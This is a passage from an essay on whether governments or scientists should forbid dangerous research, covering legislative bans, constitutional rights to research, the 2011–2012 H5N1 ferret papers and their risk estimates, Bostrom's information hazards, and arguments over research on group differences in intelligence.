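Someone persuaded by none of these arguments may still doubt that legislation is the right tool. In 2009, Marchant and Pope, writing mainly about the United States, described five problems with using law to forbid research.

Laws that restrict research can be imprecise, because legislators have to define a changing field that few of them understand. In 2004 Mendocino County, California, banned growing genetically modified organisms with an ordinance that defined DNA as a protein. The wording of several state bills against human cloning seemed to cover identical twins.

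Research bans are hard to enforce across borders. Scientists can move to a country that welcomes their work, and international bans are hard to negotiate. Every country that stated a position at the United Nations opposed cloning to produce children, but the attempt at a ban failed because they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research.

Polanyi's point that discovery is unpredictable also applies to legislators, who can't tell in advance which branch of research will produce the danger or which will produce the cure.

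Legislatures can be slow to change a law when the science behind it changes. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists later discovered that about half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but the courts would not let regulators exempt trivial risks. Congress relaxed the rule for pesticide residues in 1996. The ban still covers additives, and in January 2025 regulators used it to withdraw approval for a red food dye.

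Lawmakers' decisions about research are open to improper influence. Members of Congress once attacked federal grants for research on sexuality, using a list a conservative advocacy group had compiled. Marchant and Pope think basic research is an easy target because its benefits are distant and uncertain, so few voters will defend any particular line of it.

These are serious problems, but they aren't unique to bans on questions. Laboratory safety laws can also be vague and out of date, and defenders of open inquiry accept those laws. Legislators can't easily fix both problems at once, because broad wording stays current longer but catches more innocent work. How easily research can move abroad to escape a ban depends on the field. A biologist can start again in another country with fairly modest equipment, but nobody can move a uranium enrichment plant unnoticed. Even a ban that some researchers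 evade might be worth having if it allowed more time to prepare. Marchant and Pope would still allow legislation, drafted as narrowly as possible, for extreme cases with the most severe and unavoidable risks.

For everything else, they prefer professional norms, codes of conduct and voluntary standards that scientists help to write. A scientist who breaks such a code damages her reputation wherever she works, and scientists can revise a guideline faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Marchant and Pope would also rather control harmful applications than the research behind them.

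Their alternatives nevertheless include restrictions on publication. A laboratory could sequence the genome of a dangerous microbe and report what it had learned, but release the full sequence only to qualified people. They also describe a 2007 draft from a US government advisory board on biosecurity, whose options ranged from adding context to a paper to not publishing it. This approach leaves the experiment free but restricts publication, where the case for freedom usually looks strongest. As in the invented chemist's case, it also makes the work harder for colleagues to check.

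Marchant and Pope also count peer pressure and the fear of public controversy among the informal constraints on controversial research. In *Censorship in the Sciences*, Crable, Jussim and colleagues (2025) regard pressure from other academics as the main threat to inquiry in democracies. Academics decide on each other's grants, papers and promotions, so they can stop a line of research without any law. Crable and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 6,000 American faculty members in which 20% said they censored themselves when choosing research topics. The group that ran the survey campaigns for free speech, and such answers don't show whether respondents' fears were justified. But if they were, even partly, a voluntary code could exclude unpopular work along with dangerous work, and no court would review the decision.

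### Is an experiment speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech, and American courts strongly protect scientific publication. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that nobody can sue researchers over conclusions in journal articles on matters of scientific debate (McCarthy 2013, *US court ruling gives broad free speech protection to scientific articles*). Whether the Constitution also protects the experiments behind those conclusions remains unsettled. As of 2009, the Supreme Court had never squarely addressed a right to do research (Weinstein 2009). Courts give speech much more protection than conduct, and an experiment is hard to classify as either.

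Scholars began to argue for a right to research in the late 1970s. Delgado and Millen (1977), in *God, Galileo, and Government*, held that limits on inquiry raise constitutional questions because science is so closely connected with knowledge. They considered both outright bans and refusals to fund disfavoured subjects. Robertson (1978), in *Scientist's Right to Research*, argued that if the Constitution protects writing and printing because nobody can publish without them, it must also protect research, because a scientist can't publish a result without first obtaining it. He compared researchers to reporters, who have to gather news before they can print it.

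Ram also wants constitutional protection for research, but she rejects this argument for it. The Supreme Court has praised newsgathering but seldom protected it. In 1965 it let the government refuse a passport to an American who wanted to see conditions in Cuba, and in 1972 it refused to let reporters withhold confidential sources from grand juries. Robertson's principle also has no obvious limit. If it protected every step towards publication, Ram points out, anyone who planned to write about baking a cake would have a constitutional right to bake it.

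She is also unconvinced by the theory that experiments are a form of expression, like defacing a flag in protest. Protesters want onlookers to understand a message, but a scientist alone with a dish of cells is trying to find something out.

Ram would look instead at why the government acted. Courts would presume that a rule is invalid if its purpose is to prevent new knowledge, and valid if its purpose is to prevent harm from the procedure itself, such as injury to human subjects. This is close to the distinction between substantive and incidental restrictions, and it is hard to apply when both the procedure and the resulting knowledge are dangerous. Suppose a legislature bans experiments that make influenza more contagious. The ban looks valid if legislators fear that the virus will escape, but suspect if they fear that terrorists will read the paper, and most legislators would probably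 fear both. Ram admits that a government's purpose can be hard to identify, but notes that courts already have to identify it in other areas of law.

Other scholars would leave more to elected politicians. Weinstein suggests asking whether a restriction really affects fundamental individual rights or mainly concerns the general welfare, in which case legislatures should decide. Keane, in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, argues for narrower protection. He also describes how voters can create a right themselves. In November 2004 Californians added a right to conduct stem cell research to their state constitution, along with $3 billion of funding over ten years. That right covers only one subject in one state, but it doesn't depend on freedom of speech.

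### The German guarantee

Article 5(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, declares that art and scholarship, research and teaching are free. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted this to cover any serious, planned attempt to find the truth, so a German scientist doesn't have to show that her experiment is a kind of speech. Article 5 gives legislators general permission to limit the expression of opinion by ordinary statute, but it gives them no such permission for research. To restrict research, they have to point to something else that the constitution protects, such as human life or dignity, and weigh it against the freedom to do research.

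Even so, German researchers can't pursue every question. Parliament passed the 1990 law on embryos despite the constitutional guarantee, and the law's defenders appeal to the embryo's life and dignity. American scientists have a far less certain right to do research, yet no federal law forbids them to study human embryos with private money. A constitution's promises are therefore a poor guide to which experiments are legal.

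The German guarantee of freedom of teaching also has the explicit condition that it does not release anyone from loyalty to the constitution. Professors may criticise the constitution, but they can't claim academic freedom for a campaign to overthrow the democratic order. This condition depends partly on viewpoint, and the drafters included it with the collapse of Germany's previous democracy in mind.

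### A result that could kill millions

The main objection to leaving every question open is that one answer might enable mass death. A rule that protected all research would protect even a paper that let a lone graduate student start a plague, and few people try to defend the rule in such a case because it is very hard to do. Crable and colleagues heard no convincing argument for censorship at the conference they describe, but they agree that nobody should publish nuclear weapon instructions that a twelve-year-old could follow. They set a very high bar for restriction and say that none of the real cases discussed at the conference came anywhere near it. Their dispute with people who favour some restrictions is therefore mostly about which real papers come close.

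Many defenders of open research reply that governments should decide what to keep secret before the work begins. If officials think a project could reveal how to build a weapon, they should classify it at the outset, and scientists can decide whether to join on those terms. Everything else stays open. American policy has broadly followed this approach since a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189. It lets scientists know the rules before they spend years on a project. Requiring officials to declare their secrets in advance also makes abuse harder. In the last version of the invented case, prosecutors treated the recipe as dangerous only after the chemist had embarrassed the ministry.

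But officials who classify a project judge it by what it would reveal, so classification restricts the substance of research on the basis of hazard. Anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that governments may regulate only the means of research. They can still defend a strong presumption in favour of openness, but must then argue about who may override it and how often.

The reply also assumes that officials can recognise dangerous projects beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can predict results. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination. It would have been strange to classify a pest control project at the outset. When an open laboratory produces a surprising result like that, the government must either let the scientists publish or impose secrecy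 on finished work, which deciding on secrecy in advance was supposed to avoid.

Secrecy doesn't stop a virus from escaping. It also leaves the most dangerous knowledge with the government and hides it from voters, who have to trust officials about both the danger and the need for secrecy.

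## The case for forbidding research that could cause a catastrophe

The usual argument for restraining research is that one accident, or one malicious reader, could do more harm than later research could make up for. Anyone who worries that a dangerous virus will escape from a laboratory has to ask whether researchers should make it at all, a question scientists have been reluctant to raise. In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer compared challenging freedom of inquiry to heresy, then asked whether inquiry itself should be exempt from inquiry. He accepted that people who want to restrain research must fully justify doing so.

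### Gambling with other people's existence

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the most uncompromising version of this argument in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). He observed that older moral rules dealt with people who lived at the same time and affected one another directly, whereas the effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate and often can't be undone. Kant's test, which asks whether everyone could consistently follow the same rule, doesn't help here, because one generation can without contradiction enjoy itself in a way that prevents later ones from existing. Jonas therefore proposed a further duty, addressed more to governments than to individuals, to act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

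Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody may make humanity's existence "a stake in the hazards of action", a line quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. A person may bet her own savings, and perhaps her own life, but a bet on humanity's survival also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it, including the unborn, who, as Jonas remarked, have no lobby. Such bets are usually made for improvements that people could live without.

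Jonas also held that when forecasts disagree, we should give priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis", as Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) quotes him in *The Heuristics of Fear*. He thought it unfair to mock alarmists when a disaster fails to happen, since they gave the warning to prevent it.

Hans Jonas's rule goes further than the precautionary principle, which lets governments act against a risk before the science is certain and then adjust as evidence comes in. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that Jonas treats the mere possibility of the worst case as decisive, whatever its probability. Bertrand also doubts that Jonas established the metaphysics behind humanity's duty to exist, and thinks he left unclear how a democracy would apply the rule.

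One can reject Jonas's metaphysics and still think it wrong to risk everyone's life for a modest gain. But his ban on gambling with humanity's existence applies to very few experiments. Even a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not end humanity, so the case for forbidding research that could cause a disaster of that size also needs an argument that weighs harms and benefits.

### When true information does harm

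Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary used to argue for forbidding dangerous research. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be enough to help a skilled reader cause harm, and merely demonstrating that something is possible shows rivals that it is worth attempting. Drawing attention to published facts makes them more dangerous too, because an attacker has many methods to choose from, and experts who discuss the most harmful ones shorten his search.

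Suppressing information is hard to do well, because removing the data from a paper leaves the idea, and a public row over the removal draws attention to both. Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing. He ended by describing two attitudes without choosing between them. One is to be more selective about which knowledge to promote, and to let outsiders help select it because scholars are biased towards their own fields. The other is to stay firmly committed to free inquiry, because norms of truth-seeking are fragile and every convenient exception weakens them.

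### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

Bostrom gives a stronger reason to worry in a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it has been drawn.

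Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which a nuclear explosion requires only glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing. Few would have listened without a reason, but giving the reason would have spread the secret. If a government had closed every physics department, groups of expelled physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

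Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis unproven but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. That would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion, so deterrence would fail even if it worked on nearly everyone.

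His conclusions about research are fairly modest. He rejects a halt to all invention as hopeless and, if it succeeded, catastrophic. He would avoid particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He would also speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. On this view, a restriction can be worthwhile even if it only delays a discovery, provided the delay lets a vaccine arrive before the weapon.

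Bostrom's urn doesn't show which lines of research to avoid, since the colour of each ball is unknown until it is drawn. Bostrom admits this and suggests imagining that the balls have textures that hint at their colours. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. Such a map would help officials write narrower bans, but it would also be very useful to an attacker.

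Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap because other people can rediscover what one scientist conceals. He discusses two more general remedies, effective global governance and intensive surveillance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the feeds for preparations for mass murder. He acknowledges that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion, and he doesn't say whether the world should build one. His argument is awkward for people who want to leave research alone because, if the hypothesis is true, a society that refuses to restrict a few lines of research may later have to choose between disaster and much worse restrictions on everybody.

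### What virologists don't know

Many of the scientists whom Kempner and colleagues interviewed wanted their peers to decide which work is too dangerous. The philosopher Michael Selgelid objected in 2007 that scientists are often badly placed to do so. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) restates the objection. The chance that someone will misuse a paper depends on national security questions outside a biologist's expertise, and some of the relevant information is classified. In the mousepox work published in 2001, for example, the researchers knew how their virus overcame vaccination in mice, but could not know whether some government secretly held stocks of smallpox, a related virus, and wanted to make it overcome vaccination too.

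Incentives add to the problem, since scientists and publishers both depend on publishing papers. In 2005 the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity considered a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which *Science* had already accepted, and unanimously favoured publication. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

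Security officials, in turn, may know who wants a biological weapon but not whether a given paper would help someone make one. They have incentives too. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes, observed that access to secrets brings status and power to the people who work with them. Selgelid's point supports including people with security clearances in the decision, but gives little reason to let them decide alone.

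### The bird flu papers

The board's next famous case, which involved the bird flu virus H5N1, was harder. People catch H5N1 only rarely, and nearly always from birds. According to Evans and colleagues, 854 human cases had been recorded by 2016, and 52% of the patients had died. The 1918 influenza had a fatality rate of about 2.5% and killed 50 to 100 million people. Evans and colleagues estimated that an H5N1 strain that spread through the air between people could kill 20 million to 1.6 billion. The upper figure is based on the fatality rate in recorded cases, and it may well be too high, because people with mild infections often never see a doctor and go unrecorded.

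In 2011 two teams with American government funding made H5N1 strains that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals that best represent humans in influenza research. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They wanted to know whether the virus could acquire this ability in nature, which some experts doubted. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

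In November the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. The government passed this request on in December. Kraemer and Gostin (2012) describe the reaction in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*. Many researchers argued that health workers needed to know which mutations mattered, to spot a dangerous variant early and act against it. Security specialists feared that the virus would escape or that someone would misuse the details, and argued that nobody should have funded or done such work.

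The request was not binding, and the government promised to give the full details to scientists who needed them. Kraemer and Gostin, both specialists in health law, thought the board's approach was reasonable and preferable to a legal ban, which might have violated the First Amendment.

But nobody had a working system for sharing the details selectively. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's influenza laboratories qualified, and then stop their staff from passing the information on. Kraemer and Gostin also considered whether the public could demand the omitted data under freedom of information law. In some circumstances they could, unless the government classified it. In 2016, the board still described efforts to create a system for selective sharing as unsuccessful.

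In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading influenza researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February a group made up largely of influenza specialists met at the World Health Organization and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. When the advisory board reconsidered at the end of March, it had revised manuscripts, more information about the benefits, and a clearer account of how the virus affected ferrets, including that those that caught Fouchier's strain through the air had not died. The board now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

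The board had learned something relevant between its request and its reversal, so the reversal doesn't show that the request was foolish. But the request came very late. Fouchier had already told a conference that the experiment could be done, so omitting the methods would have kept the data secret but not the idea, and six months of news coverage had publicized both. The altered viruses would also have been in laboratory freezers whether or not anyone published the work. Debate soon turned to whether governments should fund such gain-of-function experiments at all.

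### An export licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government held that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his final manuscript to *Science*, in the United States. European Union rules require a licence to export certain equipment and technical information with both civilian and military uses. Publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison. Fouchier disagreed with the government but applied under protest in April 2012, and he received the licence within days.

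Erasmus Medical Center argued in court that publishing the paper had never required a licence. It relied on exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments, finding that the research had a practical aim and that the paper contained more than was already public. In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

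Under the district court's reasoning, the more convincingly virologists defend a risky experiment by its practical value, the weaker their claim to the exemption for basic research. Fouchier had defended his experiment by pointing to its value for public health. A scientist who claimed only to be curious would have had a stronger claim to the exemption, but less justification for making the virus.

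The licence requirement was a prior restraint based on hazard, but it was hardly persecution. It would have applied to any scientist who wanted to export the same methods, regardless of their views on the Dutch government, and Fouchier kept his laboratory.

### Expected deaths

To decide whether such an experiment is worth the risk, one can calculate the expected number of deaths by multiplying the probability of an outbreak by the number of people it would kill. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic. The expected number of deaths is 2,000 a year if the pandemic would kill 20 million people, and 160,000 a year if it would kill 1.6 billion.

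| Illustrative yearly chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths a year if it would kill 20 million | Expected deaths a year if it would kill 1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 33 billion | 0.0006 | 0.05 |

The expected number of deaths is an average over possible outcomes. If a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year, the most likely result of any year's work is that nobody dies. But if ten such laboratories each worked for twenty years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 2%.

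The strongest part of the case for a ban is that expected deaths should count equally, whether they come from a drug trial or a possible pandemic. No ethics board would approve a drug trial that its designers expected to kill 2,000 bystanders a year, however interesting the drug. An experiment with the same expected death toll from a possible pandemic looks more acceptable because the deaths are concentrated in one unlikely event and nobody can name the victims in advance, but neither seems a good reason to count them for less.

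### Once in 10,000 years or once in 33 billion

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby tried to replace the invented probabilities with estimates. They used American records of high-containment laboratories, where staff had four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. In published epidemic models, the chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of a pandemic between roughly 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each laboratory-year, as in the top two rows of the table.

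Fouchier replied in 2015 that these records were of little relevance to his own laboratory. None of the four infections involved a virus. His staff were few, well trained and vaccinated, they worked in a specially built facility, and they could be treated and isolated after an accident. He lowered the probability of an escape to account for each safeguard and estimated that one would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

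Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that he had little evidence for the size of the reductions. Multiplying them also assumes that safeguards fail independently, but several may fail at once in a careless or badly managed laboratory. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had some of the best-regarded laboratories in the United States, found that one of them had sent out samples of a mild influenza virus contaminated with H5N1, though nobody fell ill.

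The conclusion depends on who is right about the probability. The high estimate of the death toll is 80 times the low one, but Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability is more than three million times Fouchier's. By their figures, the experiments are indefensible unless they save thousands of lives a year. By his, even the deadliest virus would cause about one expected death every twenty years, so a very small benefit would justify the experiments.

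The absence of a pandemic from this work since 2012 doesn't show which side is right, because it is about what both would have predicted. A laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year would have a better than 98% chance of getting through fourteen years without one.

There is good reason to distrust the lowest figure, though. Bostrom points out that when an analysis finds a negligible chance of disaster, the disaster is far more likely to come from a hidden flaw in the analysis. His example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that was much more powerful than its designers had calculated. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Fouchier's method is badly wrong, and that if it is, the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million a year, some 33,000 times what he calculated. At 20 million deaths that gives 20 expected deaths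 a year, and at 1.6 billion it gives 1,600. These numbers are also invented, but an estimate anywhere near once in 33 billion years would require extraordinary confidence in the safety calculation.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures could also be wrong, and four infections are a weak basis for an estimate. Even if the figures are ten times too high, the expected toll is 200 to 160,000 deaths a year. It seems fair to conclude that people who want to do the experiment should have to show that the risk is low, and that a chain of assumed safety factors doesn't show this.

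### Very small chances of very large harms

If expected deaths are what matter, a large enough disaster might justify banning any research that could cause it, however small the chance, especially if one counts future generations, as Jonas did. A 1 in a trillion chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death. But if human extinction would prevent ten thousand trillion future lives, the same chance amounts to 10,000 expected lives lost. The decision would then depend on whether the chance is 1 in a trillion or a thousand times smaller, which nobody can say.

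Jonas's own rule is more exposed to this problem because it does not depend on how probable a catastrophe is. An experiment could lead to humanity's extinction, but so could banning it, if the experiment would have revealed something humanity needed to survive, such as a defence against a natural plague. A rule that forbids anything that could cause extinction would therefore forbid both the experiment and the ban.

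In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suspects that very unlikely, extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. He has yet to see a data series showing that it is getting easier for small groups to do great damage with germs, bombs or computers, though many people in technology believe it is.

These objections are convincing against a ban justified only by the size of an imagined disaster, but the case for banning the bird flu research is also supported by evidence. Influenza pandemics happen, and laboratory workers do catch what they study. In 2003 and 2004, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing became infected with SARS, the coronavirus that had caused an epidemic the year before. The Beijing infections spread to people outside the laboratory and killed one researcher's mother. Each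 step between the experiment and a pandemic has either happened already or resembles something that has. It is reasonable to require that much evidence before multiplying a probability by a billion deaths, and proposals to ban other fields, including research on superintelligent AI, should have to meet the same standard.

### Counting the cures

A ban can also lead to deaths if it prevents a discovery that would have saved lives, and those deaths should count the same as deaths from an outbreak. Suppose, again for illustration, that a natural H5N1 pandemic has a 1 in 100 chance of starting each year and would kill 20 million people, which is 200,000 expected deaths a year. If the ferret experiments led to better vaccines or earlier warnings that cut the toll by just 1%, they would prevent 2,000 expected deaths a year, the same number the laboratory would cause at a risk of 1 in 10,000.

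A defender of the experiments can therefore justify them with a benefit too small to measure, but that benefit has to come from the specific experiment rather than from influenza research in general. Lipsitch argued that safer methods, such as comparing viruses already found in nature or working on vaccines against many strains at once, could supply much of the same knowledge. If so, the only loss from a ban would be whatever the dangerous experiment would achieve beyond what those methods would achieve with the same money.

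Heather Douglas, a philosopher at Michigan State University, told New Humanist in 2022 that she had "yet to hear an actual application to public health" from work that makes viruses more dangerous. Virologists would reply that surveillance teams do look for the mutations identified in the 2012 papers, although it is hard to show that doing so has changed the course of an outbreak. Ten years is also a short time for basic research to produce practical benefits.

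The same article describes how research on mustard gas led to chlormethine, one of the first chemotherapy drugs. Nobody who worked on the gas as a weapon was looking for a cancer treatment. Douglas accepts that such lucky discoveries occur but denies that medicine had to take that route. She is probably right that someone would have found chemotherapy without chemical weapons. But a strict ban could have delayed the discovery by years, and patients would have died in the meantime. An honest estimate of a ban's net benefit has to account for such delays, and for the chance that another laboratory may do the forbidden experiment a few years later.

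The risks and benefits also fall on different people. The researchers and their funders choose the experiment and get the credit if it succeeds, while most of the people who would die in a resulting pandemic have never heard of the experiment. The lawyer Hank Greely, interviewed for the same article, would forbid doing things to people without their consent and research with an extreme ratio of risk to benefit. He didn't object to a very risky pig-heart transplant in 2022, because the patient was a competent adult who understood the risk. A virologist can't get such consent from everyone who might catch the virus. At best, a body that answers to the public can decide on their behalf before the work begins.

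## The case against research whose conclusions injure people

Some scholars object to research because they expect people to believe its conclusions and treat a group worse as a result. This harm depends on what people believe, unlike the deaths the altered bird flu virus could cause. William Jennings Bryan had this kind of worry about Darwinism. The usual modern example is research on whether genes explain differences between races or sexes in average intelligence test scores. Beliefs about inherited ability have done great harm. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised some 60,000 people, many of them because officials had labelled them hereditarily "feeble-minded".

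A limit on research whose conclusions injure people is hard to classify. Like a hazard-based restriction, it is meant to prevent harm, but the harm doesn't come from anything a reader could build or release. A claim that one race is less intelligent than another can hurt people even if it is false, whereas a recipe for nerve gas has to be correct to hurt anyone. Critics can reduce the damage by showing that the claim is false, but no argument can make a working recipe less dangerous.

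### Five conditions

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the most careful version of the argument in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He began with the dispute over *Sociobiology* (1975), in which the biologist E. O. Wilson offered evolutionary explanations of human social behaviour. Critics accused Wilson of lending weak and politically dangerous support to existing sex roles and inequality. Wilson answered that they had misread him and that their vigilantism threatened free inquiry. Kitcher replied that John Stuart Mill cared most about each person's freedom to choose and pursue a way of life, so Mill's own values would count against research that reduced this freedom for people who already had the least of it.

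Kitcher imagines a society that once believed that members of some group were naturally less suited to certain roles. The society has officially dropped the belief, but traces of it survive and the group is still worse off. Scientists now propose to test whether the belief is true. Kitcher thinks they should refrain if five conditions hold:

1. Evidence that seemed to support the old belief would revive it, while evidence against it would do little to remove what is left of it.
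2. A revival would make the group's lives worse, through cuts to social programmes and open contempt.
3. People give the belief more credence than the evidence warrants.
4. The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that a careful judge would put the probability of the belief at about 0.5.
5. Most people are so biased that they would take this indecisive evidence as near proof.

Suppose, for illustration, that the research has an 80% chance of ending indecisively, a 10% chance of clearly supporting the old belief and a 10% chance of clearly refuting it. The public would embrace the belief in the first two cases, so the research has a 90% chance of hurting the group. If the group would gain nothing from a refutation, even a small harm is enough to make the research against the group's interests. But if a clear refutation would help the group more than nine times as much as a revival of the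 belief would hurt it, the group should want the research done.

Kitcher admits that establishing the social effects would take detailed sociological work. He is more confident about the bias. He sees the same pattern from the skull measurers of the nineteenth century to modern claims about heritability: scientists accept a claim of natural inequality, someone painstakingly exposes its weakness, and after a pause a new version appears.

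American opinion since the 1970s doesn't fit the argument well. In the General Social Survey, a long-running poll, roughly a quarter of white respondents in 1977 attributed Black Americans' disadvantages to less inborn ability to learn. By the late 1990s about a tenth did, even though *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 bestseller, took the genetic explanation seriously. Kitcher could answer that people hide such beliefs from pollsters, since he distinguishes what people profess from what they privately think. That may be right, but it makes his prediction about public belief very hard to check.

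Research on the subject has also helped the egalitarian side. The political scientist James Flynn rejected the genetic explanation, which the psychologist Arthur Jensen had defended in 1969. While trying to answer Jensen, Flynn showed that average IQ scores had risen steeply within a few generations, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. If he had avoided the question, some of the best evidence that environment strongly affects IQ scores might have come much later.

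### Galileo's would-be heirs

Kitcher expects defenders of the research to compare themselves with Galileo. He rejects the comparison. Galileo and Darwin contradicted what nearly everyone around them believed, so the public was biased against them. A scientist who reports an innate racial difference contradicts most colleagues but agrees with a prejudice that many voters and officials still hold.

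He also considers whether limits on a few questions would erode free inquiry in general. He answers that scientists can give inquiry the benefit of the doubt and abandon a question only when the damage is clear. He thinks the duty to seek the truth is weaker than the duty to protect people who are already worse off, especially where there is little prospect of learning anything.

The reply about Galileo explains why the public might receive the two kinds of finding differently. It also requires someone to judge what the public secretly believes. An official with the power to act on such judgments could call almost any unwelcome finding a popular prejudice.

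Kitcher opposes giving officials the power to ban such research because he expects a ban to feed prejudice. A child who asked why nobody may study racial differences would hear that everyone knows what the research would show, and researchers would pose as martyrs for truth. He doubts that withdrawing public money would work any better, and concedes that even publishing an argument like his might backfire.

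Kitcher isn't hopeful about relying on individual conscience either. Scientists drawn to these questions will tend to reject his premises, because they share the bias he describes. The duty would therefore mostly restrain those who accept his argument, who are probably the most careful. His practical advice is to investigate when open debate leads to knowledge and when it fails.

His duty to refrain applies before anyone knows the answer, so it is not strictly a viewpoint-based restriction, but it exists only because one of the possible answers would do damage.

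### A right to equality

Janet Kourany, another philosopher of science, wants more than voluntary restraint. Her *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2016) argues for tighter restrictions on research into cognitive differences by race and gender, based on limits that other research already faces. In her chapter of *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (Kourany and Carrier, 2020), she points out that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research but also human dignity, the environment and equality between men and women, and that it forbids discrimination. Scientists accept that they may not endanger their subjects or the environment, and Kourany asks whether the right to equality should limit them too.

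The book's introduction uses the term "virtuous ignorance" for not knowing something because we have put another value first. Privacy is a simple example, since most people think a stranger should not know their medical history. Kourany points to existing limits on research, including the protection of human subjects, for which she cites the Belmont Report of 1979, the basis of American research ethics. She also cites the mousepox and 1918 influenza papers, which raised worries about what others might do with the results.

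Neither precedent quite fits. Ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, and the researcher can usually satisfy a board by changing the procedure. Changing the procedure would not protect a woman whose employer reads the conclusion and decides not to promote her. The influenza papers are closer, because the possible victims are people outside the study, but the genetic sequence would be just as dangerous if nobody believed the papers' conclusions. The Charter may also support a narrower remedy than Kourany's, since the employer is the one who discriminates, and governments can punish that without stopping the study.

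As evidence of harm, Kourany cites a 2006 experiment by Ilan Dar-Nimrod and Steven Heine. Women who read that sex differences in mathematics were genetic did worse on a mathematics test than women who read that the differences came from experience. If that is right, merely reading the conclusion can injure people. But psychologists have had trouble reproducing related effects. In a test of about 2,000 Dutch secondary school pupils, published in 2018, reminding girls of the stereotype about mathematics did not lower their scores. The harm from discrimination is much better documented but harder to trace to a particular piece of research.

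### Cofnas and his critics

In *Research on group differences in intelligence* (2020), Nathan Cofnas, then a doctoral student in philosophy at Oxford, argued against the duty to refrain. He predicted that scientists would very soon identify many of the genetic variants behind individual differences in intelligence. He wanted society to prepare for the possibility that these variants are more common in some populations than in others, and that this explains part of the gaps in average scores. Cofnas himself believes that genetic differences explain part of these gaps, a view known as hereditarianism. He thought that refusing to study the question also carried moral risks.

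One can accept the general point about moral risk without being a hereditarian, because a policy based on the wrong explanation of a gap may fail the people it is meant to help. Cofnas's scientific case is much weaker. Geneticists have linked thousands of variants to how long people stay in education, but mainly in people of European descent, and scores based on those variants are much less accurate in other populations. The scores can't show that a gap between populations is genetic, and no other direct genetic evidence shows it either.

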